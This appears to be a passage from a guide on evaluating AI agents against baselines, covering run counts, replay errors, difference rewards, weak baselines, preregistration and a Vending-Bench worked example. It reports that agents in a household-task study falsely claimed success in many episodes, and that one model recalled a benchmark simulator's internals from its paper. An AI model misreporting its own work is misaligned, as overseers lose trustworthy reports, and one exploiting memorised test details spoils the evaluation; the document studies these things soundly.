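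Two runs with the same seed may also not get the same random events. If the agent's run uses one more random number than the baseline on the third day, every later draw shifts and the two runs get different weather from then on. The usual fix is to give each source of chance its own generator and make the weather depend only on the date. The seed may also control something unimportant. In the trading study by Wang, it set the codes that hid the companies' names, while the model's own answers still varied. Repeated runs with the same seed differed by 5.4 percentage points on average, and runs with different seeds differed by 5.2. Small changes to the code between the repeated runs may have contributed, but there is no sign that sharing a seed made the runs more alike.

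An evaluator can check this by running only about ten pairs and calculating the correlation. If it is near zero, pairing is harmless but doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

### How many runs a comparison needs

That 5.2-point figure is enough for a rough sample size. If results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two independent runs differ on average by 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. So

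σ = 5.2 / 1.13 = 4.6 points

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a 2-point gap between the agent's average and a fixed baseline, such as an index fund, whose return over a given period is a single known number. The usual standards are a 5 percent chance of declaring a gap when there is none, and an 80 percent chance (the power) of detecting a real gap of that size. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, so the number of runs is

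n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 4.6 / 2)² ≈ 42

Halving the gap to 1 point quadruples the number to about 167. The number also rises if the baseline's result varies from run to run, as it would if the baseline were another agent. The table assumes the baseline's result varies as much as the agent's.

| Comparison | Runs needed to detect a 2-point gap |
|---|---|
| Agent against a fixed baseline | 42 |
| Agent against a varying baseline, unrelated runs | 84 of each |
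| Pairs with a correlation of 0.5 | 42 of each |
| Pairs with a correlation of 0.8 | 17 of each |

Many published comparisons use five runs or fewer. With five runs and a standard deviation of 4.6, the agent's average must differ from a fixed baseline by about 5.8 points for the same test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The proper correction for so few runs makes the required difference even larger.

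The calculation ignores variation between market periods, which is probably the larger problem in trading. All 42 runs would trade the same days, so they would measure the agent's lead in that one year very well but provide almost no evidence about the next. GPT-5.6 Luna's lead over the index fund ranged from 14.9 points in 2022 to −16.3 in 2020. If its three test periods were a random sample of market conditions, the average lead would have a standard error of about 9 points. Reducing that error much would require more periods, since running the agent a thousand times in each period would hardly change it. Similarly, repeated runs of a customer-service agent on one airline would provide little evidence about how it would perform at others.

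### When the world reacts

A replay goes wrong when the environment would have responded differently to the baseline. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives a traffic example in which this is easy to calculate. Six drivers travel between two towns, three on each of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, where each driver's delay is 10 units times the number of drivers on it, and a wide stretch, where the delay is 50 units plus 1 per driver. Every driver's total delay is therefore 30 + 53 = 83 units. A new shortcut then lets drivers take both narrow stretches and skip the wide ones, with a delay on the shortcut itself of 10 units plus 1 per driver.

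Suppose a navigation agent sends one driver over the shortcut, and an evaluator judges the advice by replaying the recorded traffic. The driver's trip takes 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 units of time, a saving of 2. But the other drivers can see the shortcut too. Traffic settles with two drivers on each of the three possible paths, and each of the six trips takes 92 units. The replay shows a small gain from advice that leaves every driver 9 units worse off once traffic settles.

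Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the same mistake in research on programs that learn by repeated choice. In each round t the program picks an action xₜ and suffers a loss, which can depend on everything it has done so far. Researchers usually measure its regret, which is how much more it lost than it would have with the best fixed action y:

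regret = Σ loss(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − Σ loss(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

The second sum changes the current action but keeps the program's own history, exactly as a replay does. It describes a world that responds to the program's choices while somebody secretly makes different ones. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead, where the alternative gets its own history:

policy regret = Σ loss(x₁, …, xₜ) − Σ loss(y, …, y)

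In their main example, an opponent watches only the opening move. If the program opens with one particular action, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, or 99 over 100 rounds. If it opens with any other action, it loses nothing. A program that makes the bad opening move has an ordinary regret of 0, because the alternative in each round also comes after that opening. Its policy regret is 99, because the comparison includes programs that open differently and lose nothing. The same problem arises with a shop agent that cheats its only supplier on the first day and pays double from then on. If the honest baseline is run on a replay of the supplier's prices, it pays double too.

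Arora and colleagues add that a program can achieve low regret by repeatedly playing an action that ruins the next round for everybody, because this makes its competitors perform badly. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

"Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary: from Regret to Policy Regret" proves that no program can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent that never forgets. If the opponent remembers only the last few rounds, though, a program can do well by repeating each action for a block of rounds longer than that memory. Evaluators can use blocks in the same way. If customers remember prices for about three days, an evaluator with a single shop can randomly assign each 30-day block to the agent or the baseline and discard the first three days of data from each block.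 Switching daily would mix the effects of the two, because customers would still be reacting to earlier prices. If the agent does something permanent, such as losing the shop's license, it will affect later baseline blocks no matter how long the blocks are.

### What one agent added to a shared result

Many agents and people may work in the same system, and an evaluator may want to know what one of them contributed. Wolpert and Tumer have a measure for this, now usually known as a difference reward. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* defines it, in its simplest form, as

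difference reward = R(everyone) − R(everyone, with this agent's action set to nothing)

where R is the result for the whole system.

In the traffic example, the total for the other five drivers would be 393 units if the sixth stayed at home. With the sixth driver on the old route, the total is 498, so the trip adds 105. If that driver takes the shortcut and everyone else stays on the same route, the total is 524, so the trip adds 131. The shortcut saves the driver 2 units but raises the group's total by 26. An evaluator who looked only at the driver's own result would miss that increase. In simulated computer networks where routers sent data by the lowest-cost path for themselves, the cost per packet was up to 32 percent higher than with routers trained on rewards based on this kind of difference.

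The contributions needn't add up to the total. Wolpert and Tumer describe a shared link with a total cost of 1 if one packet uses it and 8 if two do. Removing either packet lowers the cost by 7, so each appears responsible for 7 of the 8. These figures are fine for deciding whether a packet should have taken another route, but they would be a strange way to divide the total cost between the packets.

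The simple formula also holds everyone else's behavior fixed, so it misses the five drivers who later change routes. A fuller version sets everything the agent affects, now or later, to nothing. According to *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, this requires no model of how the system works, only its full state, the formula for its overall result, and an accurate list of what the agent affects. The list is the hardest of these to obtain, and *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* acknowledges that in practice one can often estimate only its most prominent part.

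*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* also describes a version that replaces the agent's action with its average action instead of with nothing. This choice resembles the earlier one between inaction and random action, and an evaluator has to state it for the same reasons.

### Replacing one component of a finished run

An evaluator can sometimes learn what one component contributes without running the agent again. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,000 household tasks in simulated homes, such as finding a lamp and switching it on. Each agent had to end by reporting the outcome, and passed only if the task was complete and the report was correct. The researchers then kept every recorded action and final state, replaced only the report, and scored the runs again.

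| Model | Its own report | Always "success" | Random report | Correct report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.4% | 45.8% | 28.8% | 57.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 17.4% | 29.1% | 20.0% | 39.9% |

Gemini lost only 1.3 points through poor reporting. InternVL lost 22.5, largely because it often finished a task and then kept wandering until it ran out of steps. A script that always claimed success would have beaten the reports of InternVL and one other model out of ten.

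We can't conclude from the scores that the other eight models judge their own work better than the script does. In an eighth of the tasks, the agent has to say whether something is on or off, or open or closed, so "success" is always wrong. In all the others, "success" is always the best possible report, because an agent that hasn't completed the task fails whatever it says. On those tasks, Gemini would have scored 45.8 points toward its total with the script's reports, and it scored 45.1 with its own. Its whole advantage over the script therefore comes from the on-or-off and open-or-closed questions. Measuring honesty requires counting false reports separately, as Chen and colleagues do. Claude Sonnet 4 reported falsely in 69.9 percent of episodes, yet perfect reports would have raised its score by only 4.1 points.

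When an agent ran out of steps without reporting, the script added a report at the end. This shows what a forced final report would have been worth, but it doesn't show that the agent would have known when to stop.

The method works here because the report comes last. If an evaluator replaced the agent's memory at the tenth step, the agent might turn left instead of right at the eleventh, and the rest of the recording would no longer apply. The evaluator would then have to restart the simulator from the tenth step.

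### Equal effort on both sides

None of these methods helps if the baseline is weaker than it needs to be. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, measured how often this happened in an older field, the use of neural networks to solve fluid-flow equations faster than standard numerical programs. Of the 82 papers they found that compared the two, the neural network won in 76, and 60 of those wins were against a weak baseline.

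McGreivy and Hakim looked for two faults. Some papers compared a fast but imprecise network with a standard program running at high precision. The standard program could also run many times faster at lower precision, so some or all of the network's apparent speedup could come from the difference in precision. Other papers used a slow standard program although much faster ones existed. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard program won seven. They picked mostly well-known papers on fairly simple problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. But papers with strong baselines also tended to report smaller gains, as one would expect if weak baselines produced many of the large ones.

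When methods differ in precision, McGreivy and Hakim recommend comparing them at equal accuracy or equal running time. For agents, this means giving the agent and the baseline the same budget, or comparing the resources they use to reach the same quality. If an agent answers a customer in one minute with an 8 percent error rate and a clerk takes six minutes with a 1 percent error rate, "six times faster" is misleading. The evaluator could measure how many errors the clerk makes when hurrying, or how long the agent takes when it checks its work. Preparation counts too, and McGreivy and Hakim note that the usual speed comparisons leave out the resources used to generate data and train the network.

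The baseline should also get as many tuning attempts as the agent. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts for a trading agent, runs each once, and reports the best result. If all 20 are equally good and single runs have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the best result will be about 8.6 points above the true average by luck alone. A baseline that was run only once doesn't have this advantage. After tuning both, the developer should run the best version of each again on data that neither has seen.

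Registering the plan in advance removes another source of luck. Before any run, the evaluator writes down and dates the exact baselines, which one is primary, the measure, the budget, the number of runs, and the rule for excluding failed runs. The evaluator can still try later ideas, and readers can tell them apart from the planned test. Three of the fluid papers gave a comparison with a weaker baseline in the abstract and a comparison with a stronger baseline further on. A dated plan would have shown which comparison the researchers had meant to rely on.

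Testing an agent against several baselines also raises the chance that it appears to beat at least one by luck. Researchers can allow for this with the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With five baselines, a smallest p value of 0.03 becomes 0.15. Developers need this correction to claim that the agent beats at least one of the five baselines, but not to claim that it beats all five, because that claim already requires every test to succeed.

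*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) shows why it matters to plan comparisons in advance. Its planned tests of trading agents around earnings announcements used five controls and a Holm correction, and the smallest corrected p value was 0.64. But 151 of its 982 exploratory tests passed the usual threshold, about three times as many as chance would give, so choosing freely among them could have led to a very different conclusion. The largest group of these results came from 2020, when buying before every announcement also did well.

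### A complete example: Vending-Bench

The original Vending-Bench has the same $500 start and $2 daily fee as *Vending-Bench 2*, and its score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. An agent that stays idle for d days therefore scores

500 − 2d

A run ends after 2,000 messages rather than a fixed number of days, so a busy agent uses up its messages in fewer days. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should compare each contestant with an agent that stays idle for the same number of days. Backlund and Petersson report the average day on which sales stopped and the share of the run completed by then. Dividing the day by the share gives a rough run length.

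| Contestant | Approximate days | Final score | Idle agent | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 124 | $2,218 | $252 | +$1,966 |
| One person | 67 | $844 | $366 | +$478 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | $373 | $376 | −$3 |
| GPT-4o | 129 | $335 | $242 | +$93 |

Haiku finished with more money than GPT-4o, but it did no better than an idle agent, while GPT-4o did slightly better than one over a run twice as long. Sonnet also ran for about twice as many days as the person. Its lead over the idle agent was about $16 a day, compared with about $7 for the person, so the extra time doesn't explain its win. But the person was still making sales when the five hours ended, and might have become faster with practice.

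*Vending-Bench 2* fixes the run length at one year and counts only the bank balance. An idle agent ends with $0 rather than the −$230 that a full year of fees ($730) would leave, because Andon Labs stops the run once an agent has failed to pay for more than ten days in a row.

The owner's most realistic alternative to an AI model is probably a scripted restocker. It could follow four rules:

- Record each product's average daily sales.
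- Reorder when stock falls below average daily sales times the delivery time in days, plus a reserve.
- Charge a fixed markup on the wholesale price.
- Refuse any offer above a set price, and switch suppliers when a delivery is a week late.

In its best run on the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was selling six or seven cans of Red Bull a day. If the script sold seven a day, waited four days for delivery and kept a reserve of ten, it would reorder when stock fell to 7 × 4 + 10 = 38 cans. If it sold nothing else and made a profit of $1 per can, it would end the year with 500 + 365 × (7 − 2) = $2,325. A script that kept the whole machine full should do much better, but suppliers in the second version may quote unreasonable prices or go out of business, and a script handles such surprises badly. The leaderboard ranks AI models, so the evaluator would have to run the script to see how well it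 does.

Whoever writes the script should be free to read the published description of the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the original paper how the simulator calculates sales, though it came only twelfth. A script written without that knowledge would be at a disadvantage against a model that had it, as would a person who had never seen the paper.

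The evaluator can now fill in the reporting table. The last row concerns the original version, and the others concern *Vending-Bench 2*.

| Agent | Baseline | Difference | What the evaluator can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, $15,515 | Owner keeps the money, $500 | +$15,015 | In this simulation, using Astra earned far more than not starting the business. |
| GPT-6 Astra, $15,515 | Idle agent, $0 | +$15,515 | Astra's balance came from what it did, since waiting ends in bankruptcy. |
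| GPT-6 Astra, $15,515 | Scripted restocker, not yet run | Unknown | We don't know whether Astra beats a simple script. |
| GPT-6 Astra, $15,515 | GPT-6 Sol, $14,428 | +$1,087 | Astra's average was higher, possibly by luck. |
| GPT-6 Astra, $15,515 | Strong human strategy, estimated at $63,000 | About −$47,500 | Astra earned a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks is possible. |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $2,218 | One beginner, $844 | +$1,374 | In early 2025, this model's average beat one beginner's only run. |

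The comparison with Sol is uncertain partly because the leaderboard lists Astra's result as $15,515 ± $1,074, with no definition of the second number. Andon Labs ran Sol six times. If Sol's runs vary as much as Astra's, confirming the $1,087 gap between them would take about 16 runs of each model if the second number is the standard deviation of single runs, or about 77 if it is the standard error of a five-run average.

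Under the selection rule, the script is the primary baseline for an owner who could install it, so its row is the most important in the table, but that row has no result. The owner should also subtract running costs from both the agent's result and the script's. According to Andon Labs, a model outputs 60 to 100 million tokens over the simulated year. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, that output would cost $600 to $1,000, so a script that finished $500 behind Astra would still leave the owner with more money.
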